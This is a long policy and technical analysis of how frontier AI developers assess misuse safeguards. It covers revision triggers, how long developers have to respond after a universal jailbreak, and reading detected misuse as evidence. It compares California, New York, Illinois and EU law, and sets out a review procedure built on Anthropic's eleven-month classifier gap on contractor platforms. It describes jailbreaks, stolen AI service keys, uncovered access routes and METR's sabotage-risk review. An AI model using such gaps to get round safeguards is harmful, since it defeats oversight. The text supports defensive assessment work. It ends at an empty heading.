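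Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Zvi notes that the Trust did not request one for the August report.

### When to revise the assessment

A new model or a new attack can make an assessment out of date soon after publication, so updating it on a fixed schedule is not enough. METR's reviews of the February report came out in May and apply only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. By May, Anthropic also had Mythos Preview, a much more capable model.

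Goemans and colleagues propose attaching a revision procedure to the safety case. The procedure is most useful if it names events that people can recognise when they happen and specifies which work the developer must then repeat.

| Event | What to revise |
|---|---|
| A more capable model, or an important new tool for an existing one | Capability evidence and residual risk |
| A change to a classifier or to which model answers a request | Safeguard tests |
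| A universal jailbreak that remains usable past the deadline for fixing it | Residual risk and the decision |
| A new route to the model, or the discovery of a coverage gap | Coverage and the share of unprotected attempts |
| Misuse of a kind the assessment left out | Threats and the number of attempts |

A developer can change a model's safeguards without changing the model. Anthropic adjusted the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5 after releasing it. Fable passes requests that could serve both harmless and harmful purposes, including many in virology and toxicology, to another model, Opus 5. Anthropic plans to let trusted users get help with such work from Fable itself. This would reduce the obstacles for biologists, but Fable would then handle some sensitive questions that now go to Opus 5, under different protections that the old tests would not cover.

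The responsible officer should have to revise the assessment whenever a listed event occurs, even if they don't think the risk has increased. Otherwise, the people busiest with the next release will decide whether the last assessment still holds.

### How much time the developer has

Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer follows three policies. It releases a model only if the estimated risk is below the limit, it keeps testing the safeguards after release, and it corrects any dangerous deployment within one month. The correction could be a better classifier or, in an extreme case, restricted access to the model.

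The researchers simulated a sudden failure of the safeguards to find out whether a month is fast enough. In each run, novices start their attempts at random times while the safeguards are working. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak defeats the safeguards, and the AI model then helps attackers as much as the pre-mitigation model would. They combined many runs to see how the rate of successful attacks changed.

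The risk rose quickly but not instantly, because novices still needed time to use the help. In the example, the risk crossed the limit three months after the jailbreak appeared, so a developer that responded within one month would have stayed below it. The three-month figure depends on the inputs the researchers chose, and a real developer would have to run the simulation with its own.

Like the uplift model, the simulation assumes a steady flow of attempts, so the developer would have less time if a public jailbreak prompted more of them. It also assumes that an attacker's further progress depends only on their current chance of success and the AI model. This could be wrong for someone who has been stuck for months on the one question the safeguards blocked.

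The developer's month begins when it identifies the problem, whereas the three months begin when the safeguards fail. The response is therefore fast enough only if

time to notice + time to correct < time until the risk crosses the limit

In the example, the developer has to notice the failure in less than two months. If it takes eleven months to notice a gap, even fixing it the same day is far too late. An assessor should therefore consider how long past failures went unnoticed, as well as the deadline in the policy. Clymer and colleagues also suggest practising the response before release, which would show whether staff can make the changes in time.

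The reasoning fails completely for harms that take hours or days, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such threats to future work. Some cyberattacks are this fast. Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes attacks by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In one, the attackers used a single stolen developer credential to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

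These attacks were not necessarily large enough to count as critical harms, but they show how little time a developer may have. For a fast threat, the assessor should give no credit for corrections made monthly. Either the safeguards must block the first serious attempt, or an automatic system must cut off the attacker within minutes. An assessment that covers both pandemics and cyberattacks needs a separate response time for each.

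### Using detected misuse as evidence

Developers can use real cases to test the guesses in an assessment. In the worked example, the developer assumed 10 attempts a year. If it detected 12 comparable attempts in eight months, the rate would be at least 18 a year and the developer would have to revise its estimate. Cases can also show who the attackers are. Anthropic's September report covers suspected state groups, criminals, spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals, and the company concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. According to WDBO, a news outlet, the report describes people who tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

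Some cases also reveal weak points in the safeguards. During the ShinyHunters intrusions, attackers stole victims' keys for AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Vetting the key's rightful owner would not have prevented this. The assessor should add stolen customer keys to the list of routes and check how quickly the developer notices when a stranger starts using one.

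A small number of detected cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare. Anthropic chose the cases in its report because they were notable and novel, and it states that they are not typical, so counting them does not give a rate of misuse. It also says that sophisticated attackers continuously test its defences and try to evade detection. Attackers who evade detection will be missing from the report.

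Suppose a developer has detected no attempts of a certain kind in a year, and its monitoring catches each attempt independently with probability d. If attempts occur at random, the same calculation as for a clean safeguard test gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/d attempts a year. That is about six a year if monitoring catches half of all attempts, and about 60 if it catches 5%.

The value of d is probably lowest for the most careful attackers, who may also be the most dangerous. Planted examples can measure it only for kinds of misuse that someone at the company has thought of. The near absence of reported cases on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models is therefore hard to interpret. Those models' safeguards may have deterred other attackers, or Anthropic may have failed to detect some. An assessor should not lower the estimated number of attempts on those models without evidence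 that the monitoring would have caught them.

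## What the law lets regulators demand, judge and punish

A regulator who receives a developer's assessment may have the power to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, or only to check that the assessment exists and is truthful. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have made rules for the most capable AI models, but they give their regulators very different powers. SB 1047 would have given California's officials and courts more say over whether safeguards are good enough than any of the three state laws does.

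### SB 1047 as introduced

Under the California Legislature's February 2024 bill text, a developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability would have had to send the Frontier Model Division its protocol and an annual certification that assessed whether the protocol might be insufficient. The Division would have reviewed the certifications, published summaries of its findings and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. The bill gave the Division no power to reject a certification or stop a release.

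The Division could still have had a lot of influence through its guidance. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to implement all "covered guidance", which included the Division's guidance, federal guidance and industry best practices, such as the precautions of companies with comparable models. If the leading developers had all begun testing their access routes every week, a company that didn't might have broken the law. The protocol would also have had to meet any other criteria in the Division's guidance. The Division would have accredited outside firms to certify that developers met its standards.

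The bill required the Attorney General to sue if there was reasonable cause to believe that a developer was violating the law. A court could award damages, order a full shutdown and, after harm or an imminent threat to public safety, order the developer to delete the model and its weights. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. A developer that had spent $200 million could have owed up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a second. Developers could be punished for unsafe conduct as well as paperwork failures, because the bill banned training or releasing a model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

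### The proposed jury instructions

The Division also had to draft model instructions for juries in lawsuits by people whom a model's hazardous capability had injured. It would have submitted them to the Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, so the bill itself did not bind any jury. In drafting them, the Division had to consider:

- how rigorous and detailed the protocol was that the developer had faithfully implemented
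- whether it was inferior, comparable or superior to the policies of comparable developers
- the extent and quality of its safeguards, capability tests and other precautions against the relevant hazardous capability
- how far the developer had complied with it, to the extent that full compliance might plausibly have avoided the harm
- how carefully and rigorously the developer had investigated, documented and measured the risks, given the state of the art

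A jury using these factors could have found fault with a protocol even if the developer had followed it perfectly. Comparing the developer with others would have been easiest where independent tests exist, such as FAR.AI's comparison of four leading models. But if every developer had weak safeguards, the comparison would have shown only that the defendant was typical.

The compliance factor required a connection between the breach of the protocol and the harm. Suppose a developer left its classifiers off for contractors, and an attacker then used a jailbreak on the public app. The lapse would have breached the protocol but would not explain why this attack succeeded. The factor on measuring risks would have favored a developer that had estimated the risk honestly and carefully, even if its estimate proved too low.

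In its August text, the California Legislature kept most of these factors for a court to consider when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care, but it dropped the express link between a breach and the harm.

### Ignoring a risk that others had found

Under a separate rule in the February text, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by making a positive safety determination, which claimed that its model had no hazardous capability. The determination was unreasonable if it was wrong because the developer had ignored a reasonably foreseeable risk or a reasonably foreseeable weakness in its tests. In that case, the developer still owed all the duties it had tried to avoid.

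A risk or weakness counted as reasonably foreseeable if, by the time of release, it had been identified by another developer of a comparable model, by the US AI Safety Institute or the Frontier Model Division, or by a standards or testing organisation that either of those two bodies cited. For example, if the developer of a comparable model had already found that question sets miss a model's skill at long planning tasks, a developer that relied on question sets alone and wrongly concluded that its model was harmless could not have argued that the problem was unforeseeable.

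The rule applied even if the rival had not published its finding, so a developer could have been at fault for missing something it had no way to know. The bill also required the Division to set up confidential forums where developers could share their risk management practices, and these might have made this less likely.

This rule did not apply to the assessment of sufficiency, which only developers without a positive safety determination had to write. The bill had no equivalent test for an assessment that ignored a known way around the safeguards, although a jury might have counted the omission against the developer when considering how carefully the developer had investigated the risks. An assessor can still apply the same test by checking every weakness that competitors and official testers have reported. The August text dropped the rule because it no longer offered the exemption.

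### The European Union

Of the rules developers face today, the EU's AI Act gives a regulator the most power over what developers do about risk. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, and assess and mitigate its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and keep the model adequately secure. A developer that accurately described a grave risk but did nothing about it would therefore breach the Act.

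Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Those that don't sign it must satisfy the European Commission by other adequate means.

Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, a developer sets criteria in advance for accepting each systemic risk and adds a safety margin. The margin must allow for errors in the risk assessment, later improvements in the model's capabilities, and the chance that people will get around the safeguards or switch them off. The developer may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable by its own criteria. The safety margin is closer than anything in the three state laws to the question in SB 1047 of whether a protocol might be insufficient.

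When the developer releases the model, it gives a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the developer must justify its decision to accept the risks and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The public may see only a summary of the report.

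The Code lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could follow it and accept quite different risks. But each has to justify its choice to a regulator that can disagree. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

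The Commission requested information from developers in late August 2026. Such a request is an early step and reveals little about how strictly the Commission will judge the answers.

### California's current law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for its models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects. The one closest to whether mitigations are sufficient is "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. Developers must describe how they approach this review, but the law does not require the mitigations to be adequate.

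With each new model, the developer also publishes summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer confidentially sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its own use of its models.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required more of developers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing, a developer releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk would have had to publish its reasons and the limitations of its assessments. The committee's amendments would also have required annual outside audits from 2030. The final law includes neither duty. Another analysis from the California Legislature lists further late changes, which cut the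 maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and meant that the internal-use assessments would no longer be public.

Only the Attorney General can sue. The grounds are failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false statement, and failing to follow the developer's own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. The law's full duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is always less than 0.2 percent of the developer's annual revenue in the year before it became liable. The developer's publicity costs could easily exceed that penalty.

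### How far a ban on false statements reaches

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Sincere belief is therefore not a sufficient defense, though it might have been enough under the perjury provision in the June version of SB 1047. If a developer claims that its safeguards make misuse very unlikely, the Attorney General can ask whether it had reasonable grounds for the claim, which requires examining the evidence.

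This is the law's best way to reach the substance of an assessment, but it depends on the developer making a claim specific enough to be false. A company takes a legal risk if it writes that its classifiers screen all traffic and they don't, but hardly any if it writes only that it applies "appropriate protections". The law therefore gives developers some reason to be vague, although the exception for reasonable statements gives a careful developer room to be specific.

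A case over Anthropic's missing biology filters, for example, could be hard to prove. A prosecutor would have to show that the company's "very low" risk rating of February 2026 was materially misleading, and that it was unreasonable to publish the rating without checking the feedback platforms. A breach of the framework would be easier to prove if Anthropic had clearly committed in it to filters on those platforms, and impossible if it had made no commitment about them.

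The gap would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident either. SB 53 limits that term to actual catastrophes, deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, and models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. SB 1047's 72-hour reporting rule would have covered critical failures of controls even if nobody had exploited them. Under the current law, a developer can learn that an important safeguard has been off for months without having to file an incident report with the state.

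SB 53 also leaves out much of the cyber misuse that SB 1047 covered. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used a model to attack a power grid and supervised each step, the attack would probably fall outside the definition. A single incident must also cause more than $1 billion in harm, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. An assessor who covers only what the statute requires could therefore omit some of the most likely forms of misuse.

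Employees may know about a weakness long before the state does. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, even when the company has broken no rule. They can therefore report an inadequate protocol as well as a failure to follow one. But late amendments to the bill removed protection for contractors, whom SB 1047's August text had covered. The people on Anthropic's feedback platforms worked for outside vendors, so they might not have been protected if they had reported that the filters were off.

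Two further California measures concern outside checks. AB 1405 deals with enrolling AI auditors, and SB 813 with independent organisations that assess AI safety.

### New York

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that set a substantive safety standard. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, it required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The governor then negotiated an amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

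The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) follows California's law closely, often word for word. It has the same definition of catastrophic risk, ban on misleading statements and requirement for developers to follow their own frameworks. It no longer bans the release of a dangerous model.

Some of the differences between the New York and California laws could matter in practice. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas a California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" it. The New York Attorney General can seek a penalty for failing to publish a compliant document, so a vague framework might itself be a violation. New York also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Developers in New York cannot set their own schedule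 for internal-use summaries unless the state agrees to it.

New York has also created a specialised regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside its Department of Financial Services. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with the office and paying its share of the office's costs. The office can, without first going to court, fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file.

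DIGIT may write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could plausibly use this power to make developers report how their protocols might fail, which would revive part of the SB 1047 assessment. It would have a weaker case for setting a maximum level of risk, because the law contains no such limit. Nobody has yet tested either reading of DIGIT's power.

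According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review the frameworks companies submit. The centre's experts may conclude that a framework is weak, but the law does not penalise weakness alone. The review could still expose missing detail, misleading claims and broken promises. If the state publishes the findings, they could also embarrass a developer into improving its safeguards.

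New York was still hiring staff to oversee AI developers in late 2026. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time appointment in September and the governor's suggestion that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". On 17 November, the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

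### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois became the third state to regulate these developers on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. It is the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2027, developers must file disclosure statements with the state and protect whistleblowers, but the framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

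The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version that one chamber sent to the other, requires the auditor to have experience with technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

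The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. State officials are also entitled to only a redacted copy, whereas SB 1047's August text would have let California's Attorney General read the full audit.

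How deeply an auditor examines safety depends on the duties that the audit covers. DLA Piper (2026) describes the Illinois audit as one of compliance with the law's section on frameworks. That section requires a developer to follow its own framework but sets no minimum for the framework's safeguards, so an auditor can give a clean report to a company that follows a framework with very weak safeguards. The August text of California's SB 1047 also called for an annual compliance audit, but the section under audit required reasonable care and banned release at an unreasonable risk, so an auditor would have had to consider whether the safeguards were reasonable.

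Even so, an audit could uncover problems that a state official reading a published framework would miss. If a framework promised classifiers on every route, an auditor could test the routes and inspect the logs. Anthropic's gap lasted eleven months, so an annual audit could miss a similar one that opened and closed between visits, unless the auditor examined the whole year's records.

Illinois also needs people who can do the audits. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". The eighteen months between the law's signing and the start of the first audit duty give firms some time to hire specialists and agree on methods, but auditors in a new field may start by checking documents because that is easiest.

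The state's Attorney General enforces the law. Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a technology vendor's summary, puts the maximum penalty at $3 million per violation.

### Federal law and the states

Congress could replace these state rules with a national law, and the Trump administration wants it to. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before New York's governor first signed the state's law in December 2025. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state statute. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* notes that the final New York law, from March 2026, is in tension with the administration's push for comprehensive federal legislation.

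The states have partly prepared for a federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. California and New York may also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. The engrossed Illinois bill would let a federal regime replace the whole state law, but only if that regime also requires equivalent independent audits.

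Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because the leading developers will operate in all of them. If so, that standard combines New York's 72-hour reporting rule with Illinois's audit requirement, but it does not limit the risk a developer may accept.

### Should a regulator judge the substance?

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that regulators should judge the substance of a company's framework. It objects that SB 53 would allow a company to say in effect that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". A company can also abandon a commitment by publishing a new framework, and it has 30 days after the change to explain it. SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it finds in a model already in use. The group wants federal agencies to be able to set minimum standards,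 update them as the technology changes and respond to emergencies.

The worked example from earlier makes the difference concrete. The developer estimates that its model adds 0.0336 successful attacks a year, above its own limit of 0.03, and releases it anyway:

- If its California framework promises not to exceed the limit, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for the breach.
- If the developer first raises the limit to 0.04 and publishes its reasons in time, it has probably complied with California's law.
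- In the EU, the Commission could reject the new limit and demand better safeguards or withdrawal.
- Under SB 1047, the state could have argued that release at this level was an unreasonable risk whatever the protocol allowed.

Supporters of disclosure doubt that legislators or officials know enough to set such limits. The California Assembly committee's analysis quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that early measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary. But the same passage warns that waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared. A fixed standard could also keep companies spending money on a safeguard after attackers have learned to bypass it.

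California's legislature and governor settled on disclosure after SB 1047 failed. In SB 53, the legislature found that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Governor Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, but Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes him as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

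Some business groups opposed even this approach. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 in July 2025, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it.

Others favour independent verification, with or without a minimum standard. Even the expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto, which the legislature used as the basis for SB 53, concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient". It cited the tobacco industry, where companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as part of a broader shift from self-reporting to verification. Anthropic and OpenAI backed that law, as Malackowski and Malackowski note. Developers that already take precautions may benefit from an audit that exposes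 competitors who only claim to, but they also have reason to prefer an audit of their own promises over a standard set by someone else.

Disclosure works best when readers can penalise a developer for poor safeguards. A company choosing an AI model for its accounts department has little reason to pay more for better protection against pandemics, because it would bear only a tiny share of the harm. Researchers and journalists can criticise a weak framework but cannot make the developer change it. The case for giving regulators some power over what frameworks contain is therefore strong for catastrophic misuse, where most victims would have no connection to the developer.

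The lack of an agreed limit on risk is a good reason not to write a single number into law now, but a much weaker reason to deny regulators any judgement. An official can reject an assessment because its tests covered an older model, or because it leaves out an access route, without deciding how many expected deaths are acceptable. The EU's approach allows this because developers choose their own criteria but have to defend them. The drawbacks are that the regulator needs staff who understand the tests, and that a mistaken approval could make an unsafe model look safe.

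### The regimes compared

| Regime | What the developer writes | Who sees it | What the regulator may judge | Standard | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as introduced (never law) | Protocol and annual certification, with the risk that the protocol is insufficient | Frontier Model Division; the public sees summaries of its findings | Substance, through the Attorney General and the courts | Reasonable assurance and no unreasonable risk | 10% of development cost, then 30%; shutdown or deletion |
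| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Framework and Model Report | AI Office; the public may see summaries | Substance | Systemic risks assessed and mitigated; under the Code, acceptance criteria that the developer justifies | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
| California, SB 53 | Framework, report on each model, internal-use summaries | Public; Office of Emergency Services for internal use | Existence, honesty and compliance with the framework | The developer's own framework; statements in good faith and reasonable | $1 million per violation |
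| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | The same, in more detail, plus a disclosure statement | Public; DIGIT | The same, and probably whether the framework is detailed enough | The same, plus any rules that DIGIT adopts | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Similar to California, plus a disclosure statement and an independent audit report | Auditor sees unredacted documents; public and state see a redacted report | The same as California, with help from the auditor | Substantial compliance with the framework duties | $3 million per violation, according to Carahsoft |

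## How a reviewer tests whether the assessment is adequate

A reviewer has to judge both whether the assessment's conclusion is right and whether its evidence would persuade someone with no other reason to believe it. A reviewer who treats these as one question may approve a badly supported assessment because its conclusion happens to be true. The developer may then use the same weak methods on a more dangerous model.

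Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of chemical and biological misuse is a good case for testing a review procedure because a reviewer at the time would have had a real error to find. When Anthropic published the assessment, the classifiers were off on its human feedback platforms.

| Step | Access the reviewer needs | Could it have exposed the feedback platforms? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the scope against known threats | Public text | It could have raised the question |
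| 2. Trace each main conclusion to its evidence | Public text, and unredacted text where the developer removed evidence | It could have shown that the evidence on coverage was thin |
| 3. Rerun or sample the tests | The model, including a version without safeguards | Not from an ordinary account, but easily from a contractor's |
| 4. Look for untested routes | Logs, settings and engineers | Yes |
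| 5. Change the most uncertain inputs | Public text if it gives the inputs, otherwise the developer's estimates | No, but it could have shown how much depended on coverage |
| 6. Ask what the developer knows but left out | Unredacted text, internal records and staff | Only through a specific question about settings |

### Checking the scope

Anthropic listed eight ways an attacker might get lasting help with a weapon. The attacker could use a publicly known universal jailbreak, find a private one, buy one, abuse a trusted customer's exemption, steal the weights, use a copy that someone else stole and spread, or ask questions that look harmless. Anthropic redacted the eighth.

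None of the seven published entries covers people whose ordinary work gives them access to a model without classifiers. The redacted entry can't have covered the feedback platforms, because according to The Next Web, Anthropic has since admitted that the report did not consider them.

A reviewer can look for this kind of omission without inside information by listing the groups that AI companies usually let use their models and searching the document for each. Anthropic's misuse chapter mentions exempted customers and cleared government users but not annotators, the people who rate answers for training. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, a public profile from Stanford's CRFM research centre, lists human annotation among the company's sources of data. A reader could have asked whether the classifiers ran on the annotators' conversations, though only Anthropic could have answered.

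Anthropic's standard of success was to show that individuals and small teams would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through its "product surfaces" or by stealing weights. A contractor platform arguably falls under neither route, so the assessment could have met this standard without anyone raising the question or closing the gap.

### Tracing conclusions to evidence

The reviewer next finds the support for each statement that the risk rating depends on. One such statement in February was that the classifiers worked uniformly. To check this, Anthropic regularly sent identical test prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service, and confirmed that all three blocked the same content.

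That test is sensible, but it supports a claim about three environments, not about every user in them. If the contractors' traffic ran on Anthropic's own servers, the test could have passed every time while an internal setting switched the classifiers off for them.

A reviewer should also have noticed a footnote in the same chapter. In it, Anthropic wrote that it would treat any period when its output classifiers were down and harmful questions got answers as somewhat like a period with a public universal jailbreak, "although worse". It expected such periods to be rare but gave no evidence for this. On the feedback platforms, the classifiers were off for eleven months, whereas Anthropic had predicted effective public jailbreaks on at most 10–20% of days. The comparison is partly unfair because anyone can use a public jailbreak, while only about 50,000 people could use the platforms. Still,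 the footnote shows that Anthropic had considered this kind of failure but had not checked for it everywhere.

Two other trails go cold in the public text:

- For evidence from before release, Anthropic refers readers to its May 2025 report on safeguards, while noting that the classifiers have "evolved significantly since then". The reviewer needs results for the newer ones. The older report also offers no pass mark, because Anthropic found it difficult to set a precise target for robustness.
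- Anthropic says that fixing privately reported jailbreaks took longer than it had hoped, but doesn't say how long. The reviewer should ask for the date of each report and each fix.

A reviewer who relies on public documents will tend to check the less important evidence most thoroughly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, examined the biological risk evaluations in model cards, the documents developers publish with new models. Automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI considers these the only evaluations with published results that readers can clearly interpret, because example questions are usually available. But question sets are less important evidence than trials with people, because they resemble real misuse less.

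### Rerunning the tests

A reviewer with an ordinary account can rerun public question sets and confirm that the classifiers block test phrases. Neither check would have revealed the problem on the feedback platforms, because the classifiers would have been working on the reviewer's requests.

Repeating a large human trial is rarely practical, but the reviewer can have part of it regraded. For Anthropic's weapons planning trial, different experts could score a random sample of the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. The reviewer would need access to the plans, which are too dangerous to publish, and graders whom the developer trusts with them.

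Sampling works badly for access routes. Suppose a developer has 40 routes and the classifiers are off on one. A reviewer who tests ten routes at random has a 75% chance of missing it. Since sending a test phrase takes minutes, the reviewer should test all 40. For tests that take too much work to run on every item, the reviewer should choose the sample only after the developer has handed over the full list, so that nobody can prepare the chosen items in advance.

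### Looking for untested routes

Comparing the number of requests answered with the number screened had the best chance of exposing the gap, but it requires logs. The platforms carried about 133 million exchanges in eleven months, or roughly 400,000 a day. The comparison would have shown a shortfall of that size unless the two counts already differed by more than that for harmless reasons.

A reviewer should also check the number of classifier alerts from each route. If a route has no alerts even though people there are deliberately trying to trigger them, the reviewer should treat this as a fault until somebody shows otherwise. Some contractors on the platforms had the job of asking dangerous questions, and Anthropic's later search flagged 378 transcripts from such exercises, but a table of alerts by route would have shown none from the platforms.

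Logs contain only what the developer chose to record, so the reviewer should also ask which traffic has a setting that disables a classifier. The reviewer should ask engineers because senior safety staff may not know the answer.

### Changing the uncertain inputs

Anthropic rated the misuse risk in words, not numbers, so a reviewer has to use estimates from elsewhere to find out what the rating depends on. The reviewer can use Righetti's, which imply that capable AI without safeguards would add 0.9 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker.

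Suppose the classifiers prevent 95% of that increase wherever they run, and the reviewer will accept an increase of 0.1 points (both figures are invented). If every attempt meets the classifiers, the remaining increase is 0.045 points. If a share q of attempts avoids them, it is

0.9 × (q + 0.05 × (1 − q))

This reaches 0.1 when q is about 6.4%, or one attempt in 16. The verdict would also change without any gap if the classifiers prevented only 85% of the increase, which would leave 0.135 points. These figures do not estimate Anthropic's risk, because Opus 4.6 may not have reached the abilities that Righetti assumes. But they are a reason for the reviewer to ask for evidence about coverage and robustness before spending a week on, say, the damage a pandemic would cause.

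A reviewer should also ask whether the rating would change if a single session gave a novice enough help, which Anthropic did not say.

### Asking what the developer left out

Anthropic redacted one of the eight threats, a section on a safeguard, one item in a list of recent changes and an appendix. A reviewer with the unredacted text can check whether any of these undermines the rating.

Other information never appears in any draft, so the reviewer should ask staff about failed tests, incidents the developer decided not to mention, and objections that managers overruled. It helps to ask several people separately and to promise to keep their names out of the review.

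Asking only what Anthropic knew would not have exposed the problem on the feedback platforms in February, because the company had not realised that the classifiers were off. Its safety team could have answered honestly and still given the wrong impression. This step works well for finding things that people have hidden or played down, but the reviewer needs logs and tests to find what nobody has noticed.

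### What METR received and found

METR has reviewed two of Anthropic's assessments of Claude Opus 4.6, neither of which concerned misuse. The first covered the risk that the model would sabotage its developer's work. METR received the unredacted text, reviewed both the 11 February version and a revision it received on 3 March, and judged the redactions against four criteria, including their scope (METR, 2026).

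The second was its review of the chapter on automated research in the February Risk Report. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for faster AI progress, and the questions from its staff survey, with details of how it followed up on the answers. METR also used material from the sabotage review, including answers to more than two dozen of its questions.

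The survey of sixteen employees was Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50% chance" within three months, so even sixteen such answers are compatible with a risk of 1% or 49%. Anthropic contacted the five employees who initially gave a higher answer to clarify their answers, but did not contact those whose answers were reassuring. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations but had only summaries of them.

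METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. METR argued that AI could speed up progress dramatically while people still chose the direction, and that this might be enough to cause the harms Anthropic feared.

METR examined five claims, agreeing with four and remaining uncertain about one. It found significant problems in the reasoning behind three of them. It expected only two small changes from Anthropic, which were to correct the miscounted survey answer and to restore the word "modest" to a description of the improvements the survey had asked people to imagine. These changes would correct how Anthropic presented the survey but would not make the survey better evidence.

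METR's official review of a chapter of about five pages took more than seven weeks, from 6 March to the delivery of its final versions on 27 April. The misuse chapter on known weapons is over three times as long and refers to far more physical and technical evidence. METR did not review either of the weapons chapters and says it lacks the relevant expertise, so its verdict is not evidence for Anthropic's misuse rating.

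### When the reviewer is Claude

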